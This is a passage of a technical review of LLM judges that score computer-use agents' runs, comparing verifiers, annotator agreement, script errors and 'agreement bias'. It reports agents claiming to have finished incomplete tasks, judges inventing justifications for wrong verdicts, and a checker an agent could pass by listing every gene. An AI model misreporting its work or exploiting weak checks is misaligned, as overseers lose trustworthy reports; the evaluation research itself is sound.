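Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier with the WebVoyager judge and WebJudge on both parts of CUAVerifierBench. They ran the older judges with older models and then with GPT-5.2, the model they used for the Universal Verifier. In the table, the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of true successes that the judge rejected, and FPR is the false-positive rate.

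| Judge and model | Kappa, 140 runs | FPR | FNR | Kappa, 106 runs | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

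With GPT-5.2, both older judges accepted far fewer failures but rejected more successes. On the 140 in-house runs, WebJudge's kappa fell. The team concludes that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design rather than its model.

Comparisons between judges using the same model support this. On the in-house runs, the Universal Verifier had a kappa of 0.53 and the WebVoyager judge had 0.31 when both used GPT-4o. When both used o4-mini, the Universal Verifier had 0.59 and WebJudge had 0.44.

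The very low false-positive rate depends heavily on GPT-5.2, though. With GPT-4o, the Universal Verifier accepted 36% of the failures on the same runs, and with o4-mini it accepted 15%. GPT-5.2 is an unusually strict judge in other settings too. Of the 27 models Sun and colleagues tested, it rejected the largest share of both failures (92.2%) and successes (27.0%). Someone who cares equally about both errors might prefer another model. In one comparison, the Universal Verifier's kappa was 0.72 with either o3 or GPT-5 and 0.68 with GPT-5.2.

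The 1% figure also warrants caution. The published rates imply that only 59 of the 140 in-house runs were failures, so 1% means the judge accepted fewer than one of them on average. Even a judge that accepted none of 59 failures could have a true false-positive rate of up to about 5%. The Universal Verifier's designer had tuned it on these runs, so it is likely to perform somewhat worse on new ones.

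The 106 runs with outside labels are a better test in that respect, and the judge's false-positive rate on them was 8%. But both sets contain runs from a single agent, and neither shows how well the judge would handle a stronger agent's mistakes.

The Universal Verifier also rejected almost a third of the true successes in both sets. People counted 58% of the in-house runs as successes, but a benchmark scored by this judge would report about 40%. A developer who used it to collect good examples would get a clean set but miss many usable runs.

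### 27 models on the same 1,019 runs

Sun and colleagues gave every model the same prompt, the last five screenshots, and the agent's complete reasoning and actions. This makes their study the best of the four for comparing models, although it doesn't test more elaborate designs such as the Universal Verifier.

They also selected 284 hard cases from the full collection, comprising 86 successes and 198 failures. To choose them, reviewers re-examined 373 candidates, most of which were runs on which the three annotators had disagreed, and corrected 18 labels. Many of the failures read like completed tasks, and some of the successes reached the goal by a convoluted route.

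The table shows 7 of the 27 models. Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL-30B have open weights. The last column is calculated from the published accuracies on the full set and the hard cases.

| Judge | Accuracy, all runs | Success recall | Fail recall | Accuracy, hard cases | Success recall | Fail recall | Accuracy, other 735 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.7% | 69.8% | 69.7% | 97% |
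| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 91.8% | 87.8% | 67.3% | 66.3% | 67.7% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 97.5% | 80.3% | 59.2% | 90.7% | 45.5% | 99% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 85.9% | 95.5% | 79.2% | 54.8% | 83.7% | 42.1% | 98% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 73.0% | 92.2% | 63.0% | 30.2% | 77.3% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 96.8% | 69.0% | 39.4% | 90.7% | 17.2% | 97% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 99.8% | 46.3% | 31.1% | 98.8% | 1.5% | 84% |

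On the full collection, the three best judges were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest accuracy, but the older Claude Opus 4.6 had a higher balanced accuracy (90.2% compared with 90.0%), so the order of these three means little. Claude Opus 4.8 dates from May 2026, and later models may score higher.

Some of the weaker judges fell behind only on the hard cases. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8 on the other 735 runs, but it was right on only 39.4% of the hard cases, mostly because it accepted more than four out of five of the failed runs among them. But GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-30B also made many more mistakes than Claude Opus 4.8 on the other runs.

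Claude Opus 4.8 correctly judged 60 of the 86 hard successes and 138 of the 198 hard failures, or about 70% of each. Always answering "fail" would have been just as accurate overall. The average accuracy of all the judges on these cases was 52%.

Sun and colleagues chose the cases for their difficulty and raised the share of failures, so these figures don't predict how a judge would do in ordinary use. They are more useful as a warning about high overall scores. A judge can be 97% accurate on most runs and still be unreliable on the ones people can't assess at a glance, where its verdict matters most.

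One response is to let the judge withhold its verdict on hard runs. For *CUARewardBench*, the Youtu-Agent Team combined three judges: GLM-4.5V with each of the two prompts, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B with the SE-WSM prompt. The combination gave a verdict only when all three agreed. It was right on 89.8% of the runs it accepted and 93.3% of those it rejected.

Those figures imply that the three judges agreed on about 178 of the 272 runs and disagreed on about 94, or a third. A majority vote would have been right on only about two-thirds of the disputed runs. Withholding a verdict on disputed runs is therefore sensible when collecting training examples, since a developer can discard those runs and generate more. It is less useful for scoring a benchmark, where someone still has to decide the outcome of every run.

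### Labels that changed after people read the judge's reasoning

Rosset and colleagues report a kappa of 0.39 between the Universal Verifier and the outside annotators in their text, but 0.58 for the same 106 runs in their main table. The two values differ because of how the annotators worked.

The raters labelled each run in two stages. In the first, they saw the task, the run and the Universal Verifier's rubric, but none of its scores. In the second, they read the verifier's scores and outcome verdict and said whether they agreed. The kappa of 0.39 uses the first-stage labels. According to the appendix, the main comparison uses the second-stage labels, averaged over three runs of the judge.

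The published rates make it possible to work out the underlying counts for one run of the judge:

| | Before reading the judge's verdict | After |
|---|---|---|
| Runs people counted as successes | 29 | 17 |
| Runs the judge accepted | 15 | 15 |
| Runs both accepted | 11 | 11 |
| Agreement | 79% | 91% |
| Kappa | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Successes the judge rejected | 62% | 35% |

The judge's verdicts stayed the same, while the number of agent runs that people counted as successes fell from 29 to 17. The average over three runs of the judge was 0.58, slightly below the 0.63 for this run.

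The team's main claim is that the Universal Verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. On kappa, this holds only after the annotators have read the judge's reasoning. Before they read its verdicts, the kappa between two annotators was 0.57, while the judge's was 0.39, even though raw agreement was almost the same (79.6% between annotators and 79% for the judge).

The revised labels may still be better. Annotators changed 34 of their individual verdicts (16.6%), 31 of them from success to failure. One annotator described several cases, including a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met certain conditions, in which the agent set the filters correctly but picked a car that wasn't the cheapest on the page. In another, the agent found a list of Brooklyn neighbourhood maps but never gave it to the user. These were plain mistakes that the annotator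 had overlooked and could check in the screenshots.

But the study can't show how many of the 34 changes were corrections of this kind and how many were people deferring to a confident explanation. To separate the two, it would have needed some annotators to read a wrong verdict with equally detailed reasoning, or to look at the run again without a verdict. The direction of the changes is not strong evidence either. In the first stage, people accepted 18 runs that the judge rejected and rejected only 4 that it accepted, so in most disagreements, anyone who switched to the judge's verdict could only move from success to failure.

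The comparison favours the Universal Verifier in two further ways. The older judges were scored against labels that the Universal Verifier's reasoning had helped to shape, and the annotators never saw the older judges' output. In the first stage, the annotators also worked from the Universal Verifier's rubric, which encouraged them to divide the task into the same requirements. Even the kappa of 0.39 might have been lower if they had started from the instruction alone.

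### How often people agree with each other

A judge's measured accuracy can be no better than the labels it is tested against, and agreement between annotators varied considerably.

| Annotators | Raw agreement | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| Two web-agent researchers, GPT-4o's WebArena runs | 89.3% | about 0.78 (estimate) |
| Pairs of graduate students, *OSReward* | 83.3% | about 0.66 (estimate) |
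| Two outside annotators, before reading the judge's verdict | 79.6% | 0.57 |
| The same annotators, after reading it | 82.5% | 0.53 |

The two estimates were calculated by applying the kappa formula to the raw agreement, using the share of runs that people finally counted as successes. Sun and colleagues report a higher figure, 0.797, for a "calibrated" version of Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. With 83.3% agreement on a yes-or-no question, the ordinary alpha formula can't give more than about 0.67, so the 0.797 isn't comparable with the kappas in the other studies.

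In the last row, raw agreement rose and kappa fell, because the annotators now counted fewer runs as successes and chance agreement was higher.

When the *OSReward* annotators split two to one, at least one of them disagreed with the final label, so a single annotator would have matched the final labels on at most about 94% of the runs. Claude Opus 4.8 matched them on 89.7% of the full collection, not far behind one trained person. It saw only the last five screenshots of each run, while the annotators read all of them.

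Careful labelling doesn't remove every error. While choosing the hard cases, reviewers looked again at 373 runs and corrected 18 labels, about 5%. Those 18 labels had already been through three annotators and, where the annotators disagreed, two reviewers.

The problem may be larger in *AgentRewardBench*, where most runs had a single annotator. An expert working with Rosset and colleagues applied stricter guidelines and rejected 8 of 30 runs that had been labeled successful. Some of these may be differences of opinion, but at least one looks like a labeling mistake. The task was to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, and the agent opened one showing a phone screenshot.

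The team calls the 27% figure a false-positive rate, but under this report's definitions it is one minus precision. With only 30 runs, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 44%.

If the expert was right, the judges that Lù and colleagues tested were less precise than they appeared. Changing labels from success to failure can only lower a judge's precision, because it turns some correct acceptances into errors. If 27% of the labeled successes that the best judge accepted were really failures, its precision would fall from 70% to about 51%. This rough calculation relies on one person's reading of 30 runs, but it suggests that uncertainty about the labels can be as large as the differences between the judges.

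## Disagreement between judges and programmatic checkers

A cheaper way to test a judge is to run it on a benchmark that already has programmatic checkers and count how often the two agree. Pan and colleagues tested their WebArena judges this way, and Li and colleagues did the same with OS-Themis. However, this method counts every disagreement as the judge's mistake, and the checkers are sometimes wrong too.

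### Five models judging the final screen

*CUAAudit* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) tested five models as judges on three desktop benchmarks: macOSWorld, Windows Agent Arena and OSWorld, which runs on Linux. Each model received the instruction and the final screenshot, then returned a verdict and a probability that the task was done.

The probabilities show a judge's calibration, or how well its confidence matches how often it is right. The study measures this with the Brier score, the average of $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the judge's probability and $y$ is 1 if the script passed the run and 0 if it didn't. A perfect judge scores 0, and one that always answers 50% scores 0.25. The table gives accuracy against the scripts, with the Brier score in brackets.

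| Judge | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% (0.058) | 71% (0.091) | 77% (0.074) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% (0.063) | 75% (0.099) | 79% (0.081) |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 87% (0.105) | 68% (0.167) | 73% (0.141) |
| InternVL-2-8B | 85% (0.097) | 69% (0.142) | 72% (0.118) |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 82% (0.112) | 66% (0.159) | 68% (0.134) |

The judges were older models, and all of them did best on macOS and worst on Windows. The study doesn't report how many runs succeeded, so it's unclear how much better the judges did than one that always gives the same answer. It also doesn't separate false acceptances from false rejections.

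The commercial models' Brier scores look surprisingly good. GPT-4o disagreed with the scripts on 29% of the Windows runs. If it answered "done" whenever its probability was above 50%, each disagreement had a squared error of at least 0.25, and those minimums alone account for about 0.07 of its Brier score of 0.091. Its probability must then have been close to 50% nearly every time it disagreed. Sumyk and Kosovan don't state the cut-off, so the scores may have another explanation, but they are weak evidence that a judge's stated confidence can be trusted.

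The two commercial models agreed with each other more than with the scripts. On OSWorld, the kappa between them was 0.71, while their accuracies of 77% and 79% imply kappas against the scripts of at most about 0.56 and 0.60. The models may have made the same mistakes, as strong judges often did on the human-labelled *OSReward* runs, and may also have both been right on runs that the scripts scored wrongly. Comparing judges with scripts can't distinguish between these explanations.

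### High agreement on phones, low agreement on desktops

Sun and colleagues compared newer judges with the benchmarks' own scripts on AndroidWorld, WebArena and OSWorld. They treated about 90% agreement as enough for a judge to replace a script. The best judges came close to this level on AndroidWorld's phone tasks and within about 6 percentage points of it on WebArena's web tasks. On OSWorld's desktop tasks, even the best judges disagreed with the scripts on roughly a quarter of the runs. Every judge agreed with the scripts most on AndroidWorld and least on OSWorld, and the platform affected agreement far more than the choice of judge did.

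In the combined results of eight judges on OSWorld, 88% of the disagreements were runs that the judge accepted and the script rejected. Judge and script agreed on 76% of runs of up to 16 steps but only 57% of longer runs, probably because the judges saw only the last five screenshots. Runs that the judge accepted and the script rejected made up 20% of the shorter runs and 37% of the longer ones. The paper calls these percentages false-positive rates, but most of the OSWorld runs had succeeded, so the percentages are consistent with the other figures only if they are shares of all runs.

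Sun and colleagues attribute the desktop result mainly to the judges' leniency, but add that the scripts are imperfect and that the judges' true accuracy is probably somewhat higher than the measured agreement. The size of this gap matters for their own trained judge, OS-Shepherd-9B, which caught far more of the runs that the scripts marked as failures on OSWorld and AndroidWorld than general-purpose Qwen models did. If some of those runs succeeded, part of its advantage came from matching the scripts' errors.

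Judges and programmatic checkers can agree almost perfectly when the question is simple enough. In *TimeWarp* (2026), a web-agent benchmark, the checking scripts mostly compare the agent's answer with a stored one, and they accept "thirteen" as a match for 13. A GPT-5.1 judge and these scripts agreed on 99.87% of the runs collected from a teacher model. Desktop tasks, by contrast, often require changing a file or a setting. An agent can do this in several ways, and the change may not be visible on the last screen.

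### Successful runs that scripts reject

Lù and colleagues compared the official scripts of five web benchmarks with expert labels. The scripts were usually too strict, accepting only 55.9% of the runs that the experts counted as successes, a lower recall than that of any of the 12 judges. The judges were usually too lenient, and the best one's precision was 69.8%, compared with 83.8% for the scripts.

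The scripts underestimated some agents more than others. On WebArena, they gave the Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent a success rate of 30.8%, while the experts gave it 55.1%. For the Qwen2.5-VL agent, the two figures were 29.5% and 33.3%. The scripts scored the GPT-4o agent at 25.6%, below Qwen2.5-VL, although the experts put it 9 points ahead. The GPT-4o judge made the same ranking error, but because it overestimated Qwen2.5-VL's success rate.

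The scripts that score desktop tasks have had more repairs. In July 2025, the OSWorld team released a corrected version of the benchmark, described in XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). According to the research group Epoch AI, this version changed most of the task instructions and scoring functions, and the team has since changed another 10% of the instructions. Rates of agreement between judges and scripts that were measured at different dates may therefore come from different versions of the benchmark.

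The corrected scripts still fail some successful runs. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked the scripts' verdicts by hand while testing a judge that can inspect the machine. They reviewed every run that the scripts had passed and found no false passes. Two researchers then reviewed the failed runs. For an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one researcher found 37 successes among them and the other found 35. They agreed on 34, and the team kept the script's verdict for the rest.

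In one of these runs, the user wanted Chrome's language changed to Korean. The agent did it with shell commands instead of the settings menu, and the script marked the run as a failure. Another task was to find a photo of Mount Hua and rename the file after the mountain. The script accepted only "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg", so it rejected the agent's choice, "Mount Huashan.jpg".

A third case is more debatable. The user asked for a new column in a table that occupied columns A and B, and the agent put it in column D. The script checked only column C. Cui and colleagues blame the ambiguous instruction, but a user might reasonably object to the empty column in between.

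According to the scripts, the agent passed about 202 of the 361 tasks and failed the other 159. The 34 runs were about 21% of those failures, and counting those 34 as successes would raise the agent's success rate from 56% to 65%.

### An audit of 150 recorded failures

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem on five benchmarks. They sampled 150 public runs that the scripts had scored as failures and sorted them into genuine failures, successes the scripts had rejected, broken tasks and unclear cases.

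| Benchmark | Recorded failures | Rejected successes | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

They conclude that 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 22%. These errors were of two kinds. In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had done the task. One WebArena agent correctly listed the five posts in a forum's top ten that recommended a single book, but the script marked the run as a failure. In the other 4.7%, the task couldn't be completed as supplied. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data.

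Only the successes that scripts reject help explain why judges and scripts disagree. When a task is broken, "fail" is still the correct outcome verdict, so an accurate judge agrees with the script.

The labels are less certain than the confidence interval suggests. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model first labelled all 150 runs. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. The other 46 labels come from the two models alone, so model judges partly decided when the scripts had been wrong. On the 104 reviewed runs, the share of verdicts considered wrong ranged from 7.7% for Claude to 20.2% for one human group. The kappa between the two human groups was 0.59, though the sample deliberately included the hardest cases.

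The audits still give similar results where they overlap. Dong and colleagues found that 14% of the runs marked as failures on OSWorld-Verified were actually successes. The larger audit found 21%, but with 57 runs in the smaller one, the difference could easily be chance. On WebArena, Dong and colleagues found 22%, and the figures from Lù and colleagues work out to about 24%. These two results are less independent, because Dong and colleagues took their web runs from the same collection as Lù and colleagues.

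### Scripts that accept failures

Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so their audit could not find runs that a script had wrongly passed. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) has the same limitation. Its reviewers examine every recorded failure and may change it to a success, so their corrections can only raise an agent's score.

Scripts sometimes pass runs that failed. In the collection from Lù and colleagues, the experts rejected 16% of the runs that the scripts had passed. Some WebArena scripts only check whether an answer contains a certain phrase, so they pass wrong answers that include it. *Surfer 2* (2025), a report on a computer-use agent, counts 176 tasks of this kind and 45 that require an exact match. The Surfer 2 team also corrected erroneous labels on 71 tasks.

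*Veritas* (2026) tested scripts more directly, using an AI agent that read each script's code, wrote outputs the script might score incorrectly, and ran the script on them. In Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, 27 of the 82 scripts tested accepted a wrong result or rejected a correct one. One script was meant to check a list of genes whose activity differed between samples, but it ignored any wrong genes on the list, so an agent could have passed by including every gene.

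These results show that the scripts can pass a run that failed the task, but not how often this happens in ordinary runs. It may be rare on OSWorld-Verified, where Cui and colleagues found no false passes.

### How a perfect judge would score

A judge that made no mistakes on the Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent's 361 runs would accept 236 of them, the 202 that the scripts passed and the 34 successes that they wrongly failed. Measured against the scripts, it would be 91% accurate. It would never reject a run that the scripts had passed, but it would appear to accept 21% of the failures (34 of 159), so anyone who trusted the scripts would conclude that it was lenient.

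On these runs, a perfect judge would therefore barely reach the 90% agreement that Sun and colleagues wanted. A judge with much higher agreement would have to make some of the same errors as the scripts.

Real judges show the same effect. Cui and colleagues scored several existing judge designs against both the scripts and the corrected labels. The six in the table work only from the recording, and all used Claude Sonnet 4.5, as did the agent. The last column, calculated from the two precision figures, gives the share of apparent false acceptances that were correct.

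| What the judge read | Accuracy, scripts | Accuracy, people | Precision, scripts | Precision, people | "False" acceptances that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final screenshot | 70.2% | 73.8% | 73.9% | 85.7% | 45% |
| Final screenshot, last two actions | 70.9% | 75.6% | 74.9% | 87.7% | 51% |
| Final screenshot, all actions | 73.9% | 79.8% | 77.8% | 91.6% | 62% |
| The same, with the task split into sub-goals | 74.4% | 80.2% | 78.8% | 92.6% | 65% |
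| Last 15 screenshots | 77.2% | 83.7% | 75.1% | 87.1% | 48% |
| Last 15 screenshots, all actions | 78.1% | 84.7% | 75.6% | 87.7% | 50% |

About half or more of the apparent false acceptances were correct verdicts. The scripts understated the judges' accuracy by 4 to 7 points, and the gaps were mostly larger for the better judges. The scripts still ranked the six designs in the same order as the corrected labels did.

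The team also tested a weaker agent and got similar results, but those figures are less reliable. The published rates for one judge imply that 102 runs truly succeeded, while the rates for another imply 111, although all the judges were supposed to have been scored on the same runs.

Script errors probably explain only part of the desktop disagreement that Sun and colleagues found. If their OSWorld scripts wrongly failed a similar share of runs, about 9%, that would account for roughly a third of the cases in which the best judges and the scripts differed. The rest would be the judges' mistakes. This estimate is rough because the agents were different, but it suggests that the judges were lenient, though less so than the raw comparison implies.

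Programmatic checkers are a reasonable reference for comparing judge designs on the same runs, especially when the differences are large. They are unreliable for estimating a judge's false-positive rate unless someone has checked the runs they failed.

That check can take fairly little work. The judge in the last row of the table accepted about 59 runs that the scripts had failed, including about 29 of the 34 that had actually succeeded. A person who read only those 59 runs would have found most of the scripts' errors without reviewing all 159 failures, but would have missed the other five successes, which the judge also rejected.

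## Experiments on why judges accept failed runs

Comparing verdicts with labels shows how often judges accept failed runs, but not why. A judge might fail to detect the fault, or it might have the evidence in its input but rely on the agent's account instead. Researchers have looked for the cause by keeping the runs fixed and changing the judge's model, its prompt or the part of the record it reads.

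### Twelve models, one direction of error

Andrade, Cha and colleagues call this leniency "agreement bias" in *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025). They tested judges on about 1,300 runs from OSWorld and VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks that often include pictures. The VisualWebArena agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash and completed 47% of its tasks. UI-TARS-1.5, the desktop agent used for OSWorld, completed 22%.

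Each judge read every screenshot together with the action that followed it, then answered success, partial success or failure, with partial success counted as failure. The team compared these answers with the results of the benchmarks' own scripts. Because such scripts can wrongly reject successful runs, the team first repaired the ones for VisualWebArena. On human-labelled runs from *AgentRewardBench*, the repairs raised the scripts' accuracy from 85% to 98%. The team describes no such repair for OSWorld, so some of the runs that judges seemed to accept wrongly there may have been successful.

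| Judge | Success recall | Fail recall | Fail recall, web | Fail recall, desktop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96% | 34% | 26% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% | 40% | 31% | 49% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 44% | 42% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 55% | 47% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 64% | 52% | 76% |
| o4-mini | 88% | 71% | 59% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 78% | 71% | 86% |

The first two columns average the web and desktop results. All 12 models in the study, including the five not shown here, accepted failures at a higher rate than they rejected successes. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 45% of the failures and rejected 6% of the successes. GPT-5, the most accurate model and one of the least lenient, accepted 22% of the failures and rejected 14% of the successes.

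### The cheapest opaque phone case

One web task was to "add the least expensive opaque phone case to a shopping cart". Anyone judging an attempt has to decide how opaque the case must be and whether the agent should have sorted the products by price. In the run that Andrade and colleagues present, the judge approved the agent's flawed attempt and wrote an argument for doing so.

Suppose a task requires comparing prices, but the agent searches for "opaque phone case" and puts the first result in the cart. Each step looks sensible, and the last screenshot shows an opaque phone case in the cart. A judge that only checks whether each step worked will find nothing wrong. To catch the fault, the judge must identify that the task requires a price comparison and check whether the agent made one.

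The team gives the judges' full explanations for a similar task, which was to buy the cheapest deodorant with the word "killer" on its packaging. The agent searched for the item, added the first result to the cart and stopped, without comparing prices or checking out. The judge wrote that the agent had added the cheapest such deodorant and completed all the necessary steps, although nothing in the run supported the claim about the price.

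Sometimes a judge notices a fault and accepts the run anyway. In one task, the agent had to buy the least expensive red blanket. A judge using the prompt from Pan and colleagues wrote that the agent "did not explicitly compare the prices of different red blankets". It then marked the run as a success because the agent had put a red blanket in the cart.

### Longer reasoning, more votes and different scales

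Andrade and colleagues varied the prompt while keeping Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

| Version of the judge | Success recall, web | Fail recall, web | Success recall, desktop | Fail recall, desktop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 91% | 44% | 97% | 60% |
| Written reasoning, then verdict | 90% | 47% | 97% | 63% |
| The same, without "partial success" | 90% | 36% | 99% | 61% |
| The same as row 2, majority of 8 answers | 92% | 48% | 97% | 62% |
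| Prompt from Pan and colleagues | 83% | 53% | – | – |
| Model's built-in extended thinking | 90% | 55% | 95% | 73% |

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the judge to reason in writing before its verdict, raised fail recall by only 3 points. The deodorant and blanket verdicts show that the judge can use the extra text to defend a wrong answer. Extended thinking helped more, but the judge still accepted 45% of the failed web runs.

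Removing the "partial success" option lowered fail recall on web runs from 47% to 36%. A partial success counts as a failure, but without that option the judge often calls an unfinished run a success. The team tried 28 ways of asking for the verdict, including scores from 1 to 10, true-or-false statements and reordered options. In nearly all of them, the judge favoured the top of the scale, and it rarely chose "uncertain" when it was available. On one 10-point scale, it gave 74% of the web runs a score in the top tenth of the scale.

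Majority voting failed because it reinforces whichever answer the judge gives more often. Over repeated samples, the judge's answers on failed web runs were correct only 48% of the time. If a judge accepts a particular failed run 70% of the time, a majority of three independent answers will accept it 78% of the time.

The team also used 605 labelled runs to recalibrate the judge's scores. This barely helped when the judge stated its own score, because most runs had the same one. It worked better when the team sampled eight answers per run and used the share that were "success" as the score. Fail recall then rose from 41% to 68%, although success recall fell from 92% to 77%. The judge's answers therefore contained some information about which runs had failed that a simple majority vote discarded.

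### Why stronger agents are harder to judge

As a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 63% of the failures by web agents built on the older Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, but only 47% of the failures by the agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which completed more tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, used as a judge, also caught a smaller share of the stronger agent's failures (28%, compared with 42% of the GPT-4o agent's), so a judge favouring its own model may not be the only reason for the drop.

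A stronger agent tends to fail later and less obviously. A weak one may repeat the same click until it runs out of steps, which any judge can spot. The desktop results fit this explanation. Averaged over three models, judges caught 89% of the failures that took more than 30 steps but only 41% of those that took 10 or fewer. Of the long runs, 2% succeeded, and in many of the others the agent opened irrelevant programs or deleted files.

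The judge's ability matters too. On the Gemini 2.5 Flash agent's runs, replacing the Gemini 2.5 Flash judge with Gemini 2.0 Flash lowered fail recall from 47% to 28%. Judges therefore become more lenient as agents become stronger relative to them. A judge that looks reliable on last year's agent could do much worse on this year's, so researchers would need to test it again.

### Self-grounded verification

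Andrade and colleagues propose a remedy called self-grounded verification, in which the judge describes how such a task is normally done before it sees the run. An ordinary judge receives the task $q$, the trajectory $\tau$ and a prompt $C$. It generates a text $y$, which a simple function $h$ converts into a verdict $r$:

$$y \sim P(\,\cdot \mid q, \tau, C), \qquad r = h(y)$$

Self-grounded verification uses two model calls. In the first, the model sees the task and only the initial screenshot $s_0$, and writes a general description $\hat{k}$ of how people usually do such a task. In the second, it judges the full trajectory with that description in its prompt:

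$$\hat{k} \sim P(\,\cdot \mid q, s_0, C), \qquad y \sim P(\,\cdot \mid q, \tau, C, \hat{k}), \qquad r = h(y)$$

For the deodorant, the first call listed steps that included sorting the results by price, checking the packaging for the word and going to checkout. The second call marked the run as a partial success because the agent had neither checked the packaging nor sorted by price. Its explanation did not mention that the agent had also not gone to checkout, which was on the list.

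| Judge | Success recall, before and after | Fail recall, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% → 92% | 40% → 65% | 60% → 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% → 88% | 55% → 76% | 68% → 80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93% → 89% | 51% → 70% | 65% → 76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% → 87% | 64% → 78% | 74% → 81% |
| GPT-5 | 86% → 85% | 78% → 87% | 81% → 86% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% → 89% | 44% → 54% | 60% → 65% |

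Fail recall rose by up to 25 points. Success recall fell by 1 to 6 points for every model except o1, where it rose. On 100 runs, 30 of them successful, GPT-4.1 mini would accept about 25 failures instead of 42 and reject about one more success. This is a net improvement, but only 53% of the runs it accepted would be successes, up from 41%.

The method also raised precision on the human-labelled runs in the VisualWebArena part of *AgentRewardBench*, from 73% to 80% with Gemini 2.5 and from 80% to 86% with o4-mini.

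Some of the loss in success recall depends on how success is defined. One task was to buy the least expensive canvas print with grapes. The agent bought the first search result, which happened to be the right one, and both the script and the ordinary judge passed the run. The self-grounded judge rejected it because the agent never confirmed that the print was the cheapest. This rejection is wrong under the usual definition of an outcome verdict, because the user received the right print. But an agent that always buys the first result will usually get such tasks wrong, so someone collecting training examples might prefer to leave this run out.

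Further tests help explain why the method works. When a single call produced both the description and the verdict, fail recall on the web rose only from 47% to 49%. Splitting the same prompt into two calls raised it to 67%, and writing a separate prompt for the first call raised it to 71%. A model that can already see the run tends to write a description that fits it. The Universal Verifier had the same problem when one call both wrote the rubric and scored the run.

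The judge model evidently already contained relevant knowledge about the tasks, such as that shoppers sort by price to find the cheapest item, but often did not apply it when judging a finished run. Giving the judge a web search tool instead of a description left fail recall at 44%, while a description written by the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite raised it to 69%. Andrade and colleagues suggest, without testing either idea, that the causes lie in how models learn from text and in later training on human ratings, which can reward agreeable answers over true ones.

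Self-grounded verification can't correct a misread image. In one run, the agent had to count the red keys in a picture and post a comment. The judge noticed that the agent had not submitted the comment but missed that the agent had miscounted the keys and was writing in the wrong place.

### Unfinished tasks make up most of the errors

Sun and colleagues sorted the judges' wrong verdicts in *OSReward* by type, using a vision-language model to propose categories and people to check them. In two-thirds of the errors, the judge accepted an incomplete task, usually one the agent claimed to have finished. Judges also wrongly accepted runs in which the agent acted on the wrong target or an error along the way left no trace at the end. They wrongly rejected runs mostly because the agent took an unexpected route or a detour, or because the final screen didn't clearly confirm success.

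They report that wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one overall and by about two to one among the strongest judges. They also say that accepting incomplete tasks was every judge's most common error, making up at least 48% of its mistakes. That can't be true of all 27 judges. GPT-5.2's published recalls imply that it rejected about 119 successful runs and accepted about 45 failed ones, so accepting incomplete tasks made up at most 27% of its errors. The breakdown probably covers only the seven judges whose errors the paper charts.

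Most of the judges' errors are still wrong acceptances. Across all 27 judges, the published recalls imply about 3,600 wrong acceptances and 800 wrong rejections. The collection contained more failures than successes, but that explains little of the gap, because the judges accepted 23% of the failures on average and rejected 7% of the successes.

The prompt's general warning about agents' false claims was evidently not enough. Sun and colleagues suggest that telling judges to verify completion explicitly might work better, but they didn't test this. The list of steps in self-grounded verification does something similar, with encouraging results.

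### Changing the screenshots and removing the text

Sun and colleagues then varied the judges' standard input, the last five screenshots with the agent's full reasoning and actions.

| Change | Accuracy | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Last three screenshots, or the first and last two | Less than half a point either way | 5–7% |
| Agent's reasoning removed, actions kept | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
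| Agent's reasoning and actions removed | −7.2 points | 22.7% |

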